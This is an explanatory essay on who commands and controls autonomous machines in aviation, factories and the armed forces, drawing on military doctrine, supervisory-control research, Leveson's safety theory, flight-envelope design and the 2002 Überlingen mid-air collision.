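# Who commands and controls autonomous systems in aviation, factories and the armed forces

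## What do command and control mean when the machine can act on its own?

Command and control is the military term for the arrangements through which people direct a force towards a goal and keep it within limits while it works. Aviation and manufacturing have similar arrangements under other names. These arrangements developed among people who took orders from other people, and they now have to accommodate machines that do parts of a task without step-by-step direction, such as airliners that fly most of a route on autopilot, robot arms that work through a shift, and drones that can follow a vehicle on their own. For each machine, somebody has to decide who may give it orders, who may stop it, whose order prevails when two conflict, and who is accountable for the result.

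The meaning of the order "stop", and who can give it, depends on the machine. An airliner accelerating for take-off can stop only up to a speed that the crew works out beforehand; beyond that speed too little runway remains and the aircraft has to fly. An air traffic controller can tell the crew to abandon the take-off but can't apply the brakes, and the captain decides what the aircraft does. Once the airliner is airborne, it can't literally stop. In a factory, anyone standing near a robot arm, including a visitor, may halt it by pressing the emergency-stop button. For an armed drone, "stop" might mean "break off this attack" or "come home", and the drone keeps flying either way. The order has to come from somebody with authority over the mission and reach the drone over a data link. If the drone has already fired its missile, the order may come too late.

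So the same word needs a different permission and produces a different motion in each place. Soldiers' terms mostly describe the permission and engineers' terms mostly describe the motion, but both groups use the word "control".

### The military meaning

The Australian Defence Force's doctrine manual *Command* (2024) defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates through rank or assignment. Its five elements are responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Responsibility is the expectation that the commander will perform a duty to an accepted standard, and authority is the right and power to judge, act or command. Accountability is harsher, because the commander accepts the outcome of everything that happens under their command, whether or not they knew of it or were at fault. The manual's example is a 2017 raid in Yemen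 that killed an American serviceman and several civilians, after which the head of US Central Command testified in public that he accepted responsibility for all of it.

A commander who delegates lets a subordinate decide and act in the commander's name in specified areas. The subordinate gains authority in those areas, but the commander remains accountable. The Australian Defence Force also vests command in an individual, never in a group or an institution, so one person is accountable.

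In the same doctrine, control is narrower than command. It means authority over part of what subordinate organisations do, including responsibility for carrying out orders. In practice, it is a loop in which the commander gives direction, receives feedback, compares events with the plan and adjusts. A submarine normally receives little direction and seldom reports, while an amphibious landing in contact with the enemy needs constant communication. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) interprets command as including the tasks of leadership, and control as concentrating on execution.

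For machines, the useful distinction is that command sets the goal and its limits and carries responsibility for the outcome, while control directs, adjusts or stops the machine's actions as events unfold. A squadron commander can command a drone flight without touching the aircraft. The operator can steer that aircraft all night and have no say in why it is there. (Where the commander states only the intent and the limits and lets subordinates choose the means, armed forces call the practice mission command.)

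A machine can meet some of the requirements of command. Its software can select one action over another, and people can give it authority, meaning permission to act. Authority is separate from ability. A robot arm may be able to swing at full speed with a person beside it but not have permission to do so. A machine cannot, however, answer for what it does. The Australian Defence Force holds that command depends on actions only humans can perform, however far technology advances. That is a sensible rule for deciding who will answer for a machine's actions, but it doesn't establish that this person had any real control over them. A commander can hold all five elements on paper and still have no way to stop the machine.

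A captain and a sergeant can question each other about the limits of a delegated task, but programmers fix many of a machine's limits long before the mission. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that an autonomous system's software embodies the designed limits on what people have delegated to the computer. The commander who sends the machine out inherits those limits and may not know all of them.

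### The same words in cockpits and factories

Civil aviation keeps much of the military sense of command, on a smaller scale. Each flight has one named "pilot in command", who has final authority over the aircraft and is responsible for its safe operation. That person keeps command even while the other pilot or the autopilot controls the aircraft.

In engineering, a "control system" is a device that measures some quantity, compares it with a target and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. It involves no authority over anybody. The fly-ball governor that regulated steam engines was another example, and the Defense Science Board traces engineers' use of the word "autonomy" back to it. The circuit resembles a commander's, with a target going out and a measurement coming back, and this resemblance causes misunderstanding. An engineer who reports that a robot is "under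 control" may mean only that the arm is following its programmed path, but a safety inspector could easily take this as an assurance that somebody can stop the robot.

### Supervising a machine

Supervisory control lies between steering a machine by hand and leaving it alone. A person sets goals for a machine that has its own sensors and computer, the machine runs the process for a while under restricted conditions, and the person monitors it and intervenes at intervals. For example, an operator on a ship might teach an undersea arm a string of commands for taking a nut off a bolt: grip, turn, pull, and if the force on the arm shows that the nut is still attached, let go and turn again. The operator then presses a button to run the whole string. To interrupt it, the operator can pull on the control stick, which returns the arm to manual control, or press a stop button, after which nothing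 moves until the operator signals again. The operator has to know whether the situation requires taking over or stopping the arm.

The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Sources differ on how much a machine must do by itself to count as autonomous. *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (Pilling, 2015), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, found no generally accepted definition of autonomy and proposed a spectrum. At one end, an automatic system produces a fixed output for each combination of inputs, like traffic lights on a timed loop. Towards the other end, an autonomous system has to adapt to less certain surroundings. Automation falls in between. The Defense Science Board instead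 counted any capability that people delegate to the machine as autonomous. By that definition, an autopilot that only holds an altitude is autonomous in that task, though it would sit well towards the automatic end of Pilling's spectrum.

The Board's usage suits questions of command better because a commander needs to know which decisions humans no longer make, however simple the software that now makes them. That usage also requires the speaker to name a function, without which the word "autonomous" means little. The definition in the US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, as Hepworth and colleagues quote it, depends on whether a system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It covers those two functions but not navigation. Pilling likewise defines "full autonomy" as freedom to select targets and to fire, so a gun fixed to a wall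 could be fully autonomous.

The loop terms describe the human's role in relation to a machine that repeatedly senses, computes and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for approval before each significant action, usually a decision to target or fire. With a human on the loop, the machine acts without approval, but the human watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, no one can intervene before the machine acts. People use these terms loosely. Pilling's glossary treats "outside the loop" as a synonym for "out of the loop", meaning no oversight. But it also defines supervised autonomy as a human "outside the loop" who monitors the machine with a view to overriding it, which is the role usually called "on the loop".

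Each of these terms describes the role a person is intended to have. Whether that person can perform it has to be established separately. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns against assuming that AI agents are under oversight just because an operator is present. These agents are programs that pursue assigned goals by choosing their own steps and tools. When they adapt and pass work to one another, the operator understands less of what is happening and has less time to step in. Such concerns underlie the contested demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons.

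### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a ten-level scale, finer than the loop terms, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the human does everything unaided. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. The higher levels shift the action itself to the computer, until at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the human. Around the middle of the scale, the human's role changes from approving actions to objecting to them, which is also the line between in the loop and on the loop.

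The scale works well for a single decision, but most machines do more than decide. Parasuraman and colleagues separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree within one system, such as a hypothetical drone that carries a camera and a missile.

| Function | The machine's part | The human's part | Degree of automation |
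|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sweeps the search area and keeps a moving vehicle in view | Names the area | High |
| Analysing it | Picks out a few vehicles that resemble the type sought | Judges what each one is | Middling, much like level 3 |
| Deciding | None | Decides whether to attack | Level 1 |
| Acting | Guides the missile to the chosen vehicle after launch | Launches the missile | High |

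This drone's level of autonomy could accurately be given as "one" or "nearly ten", depending on the part being rated, and an average of the four ratings would describe none of the parts. Treating the parts separately also clarifies what an order to stop must do. Before launch, an operator can stop the attack by not firing the missile, and the camera can keep tracking without causing harm. After launch, the order has to reach the missile, and it works only if the designers provided a way to divert or disable it in flight.

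The functions also depend on one another. If forty vehicles are on the road and the software selects three, the human who formally makes the decision to attack is choosing among only those three, and any mistake in the analysis has already shaped that decision. Automating one function further can therefore change what a person does in another, even if the second function's level of automation stays the same. Parasuraman and colleagues make the general point that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination.

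The scheme is not limited to vehicles. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network. According to Richard and colleagues, its AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. As announced, it heavily automates gathering and analysing information, but automates decisions only up to the lower levels of the scale. Part of the work of command is therefore automated, though the commander formally still makes the choice.

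### Why one level for a whole machine misleads

By 2012 the US armed services had spent considerable time and money defining levels of autonomy and planning development around them. The Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to abandon the effort. Its task force had reviewed many of the department's own studies of levels and found them of little use to designers and in some ways harmful.

One objection is that a single vehicle can be at more than one level at the same moment, because a mission involves several functions running at once, some with a human in the loop and others delegated. The division of work also changes during the mission. A drone might take off automatically, search under close human direction and then fly home automatically. The Board also thought that people had misread Sheridan. His levels supplied a vocabulary for describing how human and computer were interacting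 at a given time, but later planners treated them as steps of increasing technical difficulty and assumed that a vehicle stayed at one level for the whole mission.

The Board's practical objection was that a ladder of autonomy levels draws attention to the computer and away from how the computer and operator work together. It said that programmes that aimed for a particular level produced brittle designs, and that the services then needed extra people to cover the gaps. It proposed that designers instead ask who performs each function at each rank, from vehicle operator to mission commander, how that changes during the mission, and what the whole system gives up in exchange.

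The imaginary drone is enough to establish the point about simultaneity, but the claim that levels caused bad designs has weaker support. It rests on the task force's judgement of the programmes it reviewed. The Pentagon had asked the task force to find ways of using autonomy more aggressively, which gave it some reason to dislike a vocabulary that it thought was feeding fears of uncontrolled machines. Even if the criticism is right, a level attached to one function in one phase of a mission is still a compact way to state who does what. In *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume for defence policymakers, Williams and Scharre also treat autonomy as a capability that operates within organisations, policies and human control, which is compatible with using levels in this way.

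Even a complete table of functions and levels doesn't show who may change the entries. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* calls the power to switch automation on or off "invocation authority", and cites earlier findings that this power affects performance, workload and situational awareness independently of which function is automated. Pilling distinguishes three arrangements. Under adjustable autonomy, the human decides which tasks to delegate. Under adaptive autonomy, the computer has exclusive control of the system and decides which tasks to give the human. Under mixed initiative, they share the allocation, and either may request that the other take on a task. Two drones could have identical tables and still differ in whether the operator can take a task back without the computer's agreement.

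## Why might the question of command decide how much autonomy to grant?

If an operator can take a task back from a machine, it is reasonable to ask afterwards why the operator left the machine to do it. If the operator had no such power, the question has to go to somebody else, and sometimes there is nobody to ask. The case for letting command and control decide how much autonomy a machine gets starts from this worry. It can be set out in steps:

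1. Giving a machine autonomy in some function means delegating decisions to it, within limits.
2. The machine can't answer for those decisions, so a person or an organisation has to.
3. Nobody can fairly answer for a delegated task unless someone is able to set its limits, notice when the machine breaches them, and intervene.
4. Where nobody can do those things, the machine has more autonomy than anyone can answer for.
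5. So nobody should grant a machine more autonomy than people can command and control.

The conclusion sets only an upper limit on autonomy. How much autonomy would be useful to a factory manager within that limit depends on cost, workload and what the machine does well.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The "someone" in it can be several people, such as an engineer who sets a speed limit, a supervisor who watches and a worker beside the stop button. But the demand for intervention looks too strong as stated, because a gunner is responsible for where a shell lands even though nobody can call it back.

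### Who holds this view

Different authors support different parts of the argument, but there is no consensus on the whole. In a 2017 paper, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the US government, treated autonomy as a delegation of decision rights, which is premise 1. It added that the consequences of such delegations are not well understood, which is a reason to study command but not a claim that command should decide how much autonomy to grant. Simonetti and Tripodi, writing in a US Marine Corps journal, expect machines to speed up observing, interpreting and acting, but think the decision phase will still require a human "on the loop". The Australian doctrine that only humans can command supports premise 2.

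Not every source puts command at the centre. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, treats trust as the main question. It describes "the crux" as whether the people who rely on an autonomous system will accept being vulnerable to it. A U.S. Air Force report on autonomy lists command and control systems alongside cyber security, reliability, communications links and software verification, and does not indicate that any one of these governs the rest.

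### Keeping ability, authority and responsibility in line

The best support for premise 3 comes from a 2012 framework by Frank Flemisch and other researchers on human-machine systems, who had mainly partly automated cars in mind. It relates ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability includes the skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out, as well as resources such as time. People assign responsibility beforehand to motivate an actor and assess it afterwards to hold the actor to account.

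The rule is that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for the parts of a task they have permission to control, and that permission should cover only what they are able to control. Suppose a shift supervisor is responsible for eight robots but needs a technician's permission to halt any of them. The supervisor's responsibility then exceeds their authority. If the company gives the supervisor a stop button but seats them where they can see only two of the robots, their authority exceeds their ability. An extreme violation of this rule would be a machine that does the whole task while a human keeps all the responsibility.

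The framework also covers invocation authority. For example, a car's automation might be allowed to suggest taking over the steering but not to take over unasked.

The researchers knowingly broke their own rule in a European project on highly automated vehicles. The automation could take over in an emergency that developed too fast for the driver to handle, but the driver could still override it because the law at the time required drivers to have that power. The rule is therefore an aim that designers weigh against other demands. The researchers defended it partly by arguing that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they can't influence. Their trials in simulators and vehicles examined whether drivers understood and accepted transfers of control, not whether consistent designs crash less often.

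### Accidents as failures of control

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) gives a reason to care about command that is more about safety than fairness. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a safety-critical industry as a hierarchy of controllers. Legislators and regulators are at the top, followed by company managers, human operators and automatic controllers, with the physical process at the bottom. Each level imposes constraints on the one below and needs feedback on whether those constraints hold. In her account, an accident happens when control somewhere in this structure is inadequate and the process breaks a safety constraint.

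A controller at any level needs four things: a goal, including the constraints to enforce; a way to act on the process; a way to observe it; and a model of how it works and what state it is in. A thermostat's model is little more than the current temperature and the target. An oil company's chief executive needs a coarser but much wider model that covers the state of all the refineries.

When the model and the process diverge, four types of unsafe control action can follow. Thomas (2019), in course slides on Leveson's method of hazard analysis, words them in a way that fits orders to machines. Applied to the order "stop", they are:

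- Nobody gives the order, and its absence causes the hazard. A robot arm keeps moving towards a worker.
- Somebody gives the order, and the order causes the hazard. A crew brakes when too little runway remains.
- The order comes too early, too late or out of sequence. A drone operator calls off an attack after the missile has gone.
- The action ends too soon or lasts too long. A supervisor releases a stopped robot while a technician is still inside its fence.

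Stopping is the wrong action in one of these cases, so a person who has a stop button but does not understand the machine well may make things worse. Feedback can also mislead operators. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to move and a signal indicated that it had. The valve had not moved, and the signal showed only that power had reached it. A light that confirms a stop command to a robot could be wired the same way.

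Failures often start well above the person at the controls. In 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters used newer, jam-resistant radios whose transmissions the helicopters could not receive. The fighter pilots had instructions to switch to an older mode for certain types of aircraft, but the list of those types omitted the Black Hawks. Humans controlled every aircraft, and the chain of command still failed to give the pilots an instruction they needed.

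Leveson would let managers set objectives and leave the means to others, much as in mission command, provided that they state clearly what matters and get feedback on whether it is happening. Investigators of the losses of the Milstar satellite, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander all noted that managers had poorly handled the shift from overseeing the work to merely staying informed about it.

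This gives premise 3 a practical basis, because any controller of a delegated task needs limits on it, a way to observe it and a means of acting. But the theory is so broad that almost any accident can be described as a failure of control, so its fit with past accidents is weak evidence that command matters more than, say, better components. Its value is in helping investigators and designers decide where to look.

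### The time test

Each of the things a controller needs takes time to use. A person has to observe the process, update their model of it, compare it with the goal, and act through whatever link connects them to the machine. If the person is to prevent the harm, the delays must add up to less than the time available:

time to notice + understand + decide + transmit + act < time to harm

The available time runs from when the danger could first be noticed until the harm occurs. "Act" covers the machine's own response, such as braking. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, and a real assessment would need measured human response times.

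A robot arm 0.5 m from a worker and moving towards them at 1 m/s reaches them in 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5 seconds. A drone flying at 20 m/s towards a border that it must not cross, 3 km away, reaches the border in 3,000 ÷ 20 = 150 seconds.

| Step | Robot arm | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.3 s | 15 s |
| Understand | 0.2 s | 25 s |
| Decide | 0.2 s | 40 s |
| Transmit | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Act | 0.3 s | 8 s |
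| Total | 1.2 s | 90 s |
| Time to harm | 0.5 s | 150 s |
| Result | Fails by 0.7 s | Passes with 60 s to spare |

The arm needs 1.05 m to stop but has only 0.5 m. It travels 0.9 m before braking begins and another 0.15 m during braking, if it slows evenly over 0.3 seconds. A more attentive supervisor wouldn't help much, because the hand movement and the braking alone take the whole half-second.

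The drone turns back in time only if the operator already has permission to turn it round. If the operator must first call a commander, which adds 90 seconds, the total rises to 180 seconds and the drone crosses the border. Leveson notes that organisations commonly deal with such lags by delegating responsibility to a lower level, where information arrives sooner. For the drone, that would mean giving the operator standing authority to turn it back. For the arm, it would mean delegating the decision to stop to a machine. A sensor that detects the worker at 0.5 m and triggers a stop within 0.1 seconds would halt the arm after 0.25 m, leaving 0.25 m to spare.

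When a human can't intervene in time, people can still exercise command through the limits they set before the machine starts. For example, somebody decides beforehand at what distance a sensor should trigger. A manager could instead put up a fence or cap a robot arm's speed at 0.25 m/s, which stretches the time to harm to 2 seconds and gives a supervisor time to intervene. Distance serves a similar purpose in air traffic control, where ample separation between aircraft allows controllers to correct a mistake before it affects safety (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*).

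*Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct control in the present from control "from the past". Its example of control from the past is rules of engagement, the instructions that tell a force when it may fire. People write these in advance, train soldiers in them or build them into computers, and apply them later. The paper also describes a philosophical argument about a drunk driver, who may be too drunk to avoid a crash when it happens but is still to blame for having chosen to drink knowing that they would have to drive. By the same reasoning, a commander who could have set better limits or not sent the weapon can be responsible for an attack that nobody could have interrupted.

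This repairs premise 3, which now requires that someone either be able to intervene in time or have set limits that hold for as long as nobody can. A gunner firing a shell meets this standard if the gunner knew what was in the target area and the shell's flight was short. But Flemisch and colleagues argue that as more time passes and the situation grows more complex, the outcome becomes so unpredictable that most people would no longer call the control effective or meaningful. One remedy they discuss is to confine the machine to a geographic area. This works well for a fenced-in robot, because conditions inside the fence hardly change, but less well on a battlefield, where people can walk into the area after the commander has approved it.

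### If the machine is reliable enough

Limits set in advance work only if the machine keeps to them, so one could argue that reliability matters more than command. Nobody approves the firing of a car's airbag, and few drivers would want to. If a machine has a long record of causing less harm than people do in the same task, requiring a human to supervise it may lead to deaths because the human reacts too late or intervenes wrongly. Inagaki and Sheridan dispute the common maxim that "the human must have final authority over the automation." They say that whether it is correct depends on the context, because human capabilities are limited, and they argue for letting a machine initiate a transfer of authority to itself.

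The standard reply is Leveson's argument that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety," which *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists first among her lessons. A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its designers specified, but that may be the wrong thing. For example, Mars Polar Lander's software registered a landing that hadn't happened and shut down the descent engines. Dulac and colleagues point out that people can also be reliable but unsafe, as when employees consistently meet production goals at the expense of safety.

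This reply defeats a crude version of the rival view, in which engineers add up the failure rates of components. It is weaker against someone who measures the accidents of the whole system, people included. Dulac and colleagues themselves say the proper way to compare organisations' safety is by accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation, which is the measure a defender of reliability would ask for.

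An accident record covers only the conditions in which it was collected. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software on Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory. The change violated an assumption in the software, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch. Doctors began to fit children with pacemakers whose safety analysis had assumed adults lying quietly in a surgery. In both cases the earlier record was accurate but no longer applied, and somebody had to notice that and have the authority to withdraw or change the system. A record of reliability can justify fewer interventions from minute to minute, perhaps none, but somebody still has to do that longer-term job. Where conditions are stable and the record is long, the job may be small, and reliability then largely decides in practice how much autonomy to grant.

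### If designers have already made the decisions

Other critics would examine a machine's design before asking who controls it. Before anyone operates the machine, engineers have decided what it can sense, how fast it moves, what it displays and whether the stop button works in every mode. According to Dulac and colleagues, the most effective ways to make a system safe are to eliminate hazards or make them much less likely, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. Similarly, if engineers make a robot too weak to injure anyone, no one has to stand by to stop it.

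Design also shapes the operator's mistakes. In May 2016 a Tesla driving on its Autopilot system hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. As Dobbe recounts, US accident investigators acknowledged errors by both drivers. They also found that the car's design let a driver stay disengaged for long periods, and that the system could not identify a lorry crossing its path. The Tesla's driver was formally in command throughout. Dobbe also cites critics who fear that rules requiring human oversight will lead to rubber-stamping and leave front-line operators to take the blame for failures they could hardly have influenced.

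Defenders of the command argument can accept nearly all of this. Leveson's hierarchy has one branch for developing a system and another for operating it, with channels between them, so designers who fix a machine's limits are already exercising control. Their work can go wrong because nobody is in charge. The Milstar satellite was lost because of a typing error in data loaded into the launcher's guidance software, and each group of developers had thought another group was testing with the actual data.

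If "command" covers design reviews, purchasing and safety standards as well as orders, then almost every decision about a machine is a question of command, and it's hard to see what is ruled out by the claim that command decides how much autonomy to grant. The claim keeps some content if its defenders insist on naming, for each limit built into the machine, who chose it, who can change it and who finds out when it fails. Naming these people is separate from designing the machine well, since an excellent design can leave them unidentified and a company could name them all and still sell a dangerous robot.

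### If there is no single question

The last objection is that the systems have too little in common. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military uses of AI ranging from intelligence analysis and target recommendations to swarms, logistics and office work, and shows that a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. It argues that people should name the particular system and its use. The paper is about the word "AI", but its argument extends easily to the question of command. One example is Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine and says it has built a facial-recognition system from billions of images. The paper questions whether collecting the images was legal and how reliable the system is. A perfect chain of command would resolve neither doubt, whereas command is nearly the whole problem when a weapon has lost its link to its operator.

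This is a good reason to expect different answers, but it counts less against asking the same question each time, since the time test was informative about both the arm and the drone even though it gave opposite results. Wood and colleagues also say that the context and limits of use usually matter more than the system itself to whether a use is permissible. Somebody has to set those limits, so the question of command still matters.

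Researchers in industrial safety took a military author's points about commanding autonomous systems and considered whether each would hold in civilian organisations. They chose the military as an extreme case, with huge risks and heavy investment in autonomy. Their comparison is reasoned commentary, without measurements. They agreed that humans should remain in charge and take responsibility, but doubted the military author's demand that a leader be able to regain control at any time. A manager who has delegated a complete task, including its decisions, returns to a mass of unfamiliar data and will struggle to take over at once. The manager may also be reluctant to take control because it means taking on responsibility, and the researchers cite findings that people judge machines by the harm done but judge humans by their intentions.

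Dulac and colleagues also distinguish between peace and war. On an aircraft carrier in peacetime, the main goal is to get aircraft up and down safely, and the crew can delay or divert flights when conditions are risky. In combat the mission may come first, and the crew loses that freedom. They found no statistics comparing accident rates in the two conditions, so they could only point to individual accidents. If they are right, a crew that can supervise a given degree of autonomy in exercises may be unable to control the same machine in battle. Most factories don't face that change, though a tight production deadline can have a similar effect.

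The industrial researchers also saw a danger in letting senior people take over systems remotely. During the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, the plant's director, Masao Yoshida, ran operations on site. The researchers think that if the company's managers or the prime minister had been able to take direct control, they would probably have done so and made major mistakes. This is a guess, but it shows a problem with premise 3, which is met as long as someone can intervene, even if it is the wrong person. The researchers suggest giving some operators a degree of autonomy that nobody higher up may override. A chief executive who took control anyway would be committing a violation and would be responsible for the consequences.

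## Who has the final say in a cockpit?

An airline captain already has much of the protection that those researchers wanted for operators. The airline can dismiss a captain after the flight, but during the flight the law gives the captain the final decision. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the worldwide standard in *Rules of the Air* (2024), which gives the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) uses the same words. In the United States, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the online code of federal regulations (eCFR), also gives the pilot in command final authority and makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft's operation.

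Under ICAO's text, the captain is responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not". The US rule for airlines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), also gives captains full authority over the other crew members in flight, including those whose duties the captain is not certified to perform. This is in tension with the principle that authority should not exceed ability, but the rule is written this way so that nobody on board has to work out who is in charge.

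### What "final" means when a controller gives an order

Air traffic controllers also give orders to aircraft, and pilots normally have to obey them. Under the eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, a pilot may deviate from an accepted clearance only after getting an amended one, in an emergency, or to follow an instruction from the onboard collision-avoidance system. A pilot who is unsure what the clearance means must ask at once.

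A captain who wants to fly round a thunderstorm asks the controller for a turn and waits for the answer. If the aircraft is on fire, the captain turns first and tells the controller as soon as possible. In an emergency that needs immediate action, § 91.3 lets the pilot in command break any rule in that part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires. The regulator can demand a written report afterwards.

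The captain's "final authority" is therefore narrower than it sounds. In normal operations, the controller decides which altitude the aircraft may use, because the controller can see the other traffic and the captain mostly can't. The captain decides when an emergency justifies departing from the controller's instructions, and has to defend that decision later.

### Limits a pilot can and can't push through

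On modern airliners, a computer relays the pilot's commands to the aircraft's control surfaces, and its designers had to decide what it should do when a command is dangerous. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two largest manufacturers, Airbus and Boeing, handle this. Both start from the flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Airbus sets "hard" limits at the edge of the envelope, which the pilot can't exceed in normal operation. Boeing has traditionally set "soft" limits, which the pilot can override despite warnings and resistance from the controls.

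Suppose that a pilot sees another aircraft dead ahead and rolls into the steepest turn available. In a level turn the wings have to carry more than the aircraft's weight, by a factor that depends on the angle of bank:

load factor = 1 ÷ cos(bank angle)

In a level turn, the load factor is 1.22 at 35° of bank, 2.56 at 67° and 3.86 at 75°. Certification rules require a large airliner to withstand a load factor of at least 2.5 without lasting damage, and they add a 50% safety margin, which brings the minimum strength to 3.75.

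If the pilot of an Airbus A320 holds the sidestick fully to one side, the aircraft rolls to a bank of 67° and no further. If the pilot then lets go, it returns to 33°. A separate limit keeps the load factor to about 2.5, so the pilot gets roughly the hardest turn that the structure is certain to survive, without having to judge how hard that is.

A Boeing 777 pilot banks the aircraft by turning a control wheel. Past about 35° of bank, the wheel pushes back, and if the pilot releases it, the aircraft rolls back to a gentler bank. A pilot who keeps turning the wheel against this force can bank past 67° and reach 75°. Holding altitude at 75° would take a load factor of 3.86, which might break the aircraft. The pilot decides whether the tighter turn is worth the risk.

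The argument for the hard limit is mostly about time. A frightened pilot has only a second or two to react, and the computer applies the limit immediately every time. A pilot who knows the limit is there can also use full control without fear of overdoing it. The argument for the soft limit is that designers can't foresee every emergency, and damaging the aircraft is better than a collision. The soft limit also leaves the means of acting with the person who has to answer for the result, as premise 3 of the command argument requires.

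Hard limits don't change who is legally in command of an Airbus, but they remove an option, somewhat as an engine's maximum thrust does. Maximum thrust is a physical limit of the engine, though, whereas engineers chose the 67° bank limit and regulators accepted it long before the pilot saw the other aircraft. According to an American regulator's summary reproduced by Kahn and colleagues, Airbus acknowledges this in its stated principles, which require automation to let the pilot use the whole safe flight envelope in extraordinary circumstances. Boeing's list instead begins with the pilot as final authority.

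The good safety records of both manufacturers make it hard to call either philosophy reckless. Kahn and colleagues go too far in taking those records as proof that either philosophy works if design, training and operations apply it consistently, because the two fleets differ in much besides their limits and nobody has tested the limits separately. Both philosophies have exceptions. An Airbus loses some of its hard limits after certain failures, as happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, and Boeing's 737 MAX carried software that could repeatedly push the nose down against the pilots' inputs.

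### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which warns pilots early enough to avoid a hard turn at the last moment. It uses signals from nearby aircraft to work out whether one of them is on a collision course. It first announces the traffic and, if the danger grows, issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken order to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots are then carrying out a machine's decision, which is the reverse of how people usually picture automation.

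On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for this part of German airspace. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed what followed in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

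One controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had put the radar into a fallback mode without its visual conflict warning, and he didn't know the warning was missing. The main telephone lines were also off. A controller in Karlsruhe got a warning about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through. The Zurich controller was giving most of his attention to a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen on another frequency.

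| Seconds to collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic | |
| 43 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 ft |
| 36 | Starts to descend; TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent | Finishes his order |
| 34 | | Captain switches off the autopilot and descends | |
| 33 | Copilot points out that TCAS says "climb"; the instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | | |
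| 29 | Instructor acknowledges the repeated order | | Repeats the order, then reports the other aircraft on the wrong side |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Misses the report |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb; copilot says so again | | |
| 0 | Collides at 34,890 ft | Collides at 34,890 ft | |

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. Either source of orders would probably have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. The controller had told only the Tupolev to descend, so if the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed some 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS ordered, the two aircraft would have been moving apart vertically.

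The Tupolev crew had reasons for following the controller instead of TCAS. Their airline's manual described air traffic control as the main condition of collision avoidance and called the response to "climb, climb" a recommendation, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS order. The crew had received TCAS training, but the airline had no simulator for practice, and neither pilot at the controls had followed a real resolution advisory. They were already descending when the order to climb came, and the controller's second call ended their discussion of it.

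It was even unclear from the documents who was pilot in command. A commander under supervision was flying from the left seat, with an instructor on his right. The airline's documents named the commander as pilot in command, but the aviation ministry's named the instructor. The BFU concluded that it was the instructor, who had also chosen to follow the controller's order. The copilot who twice pointed out the conflict was sitting behind them and had no official function on the flight.

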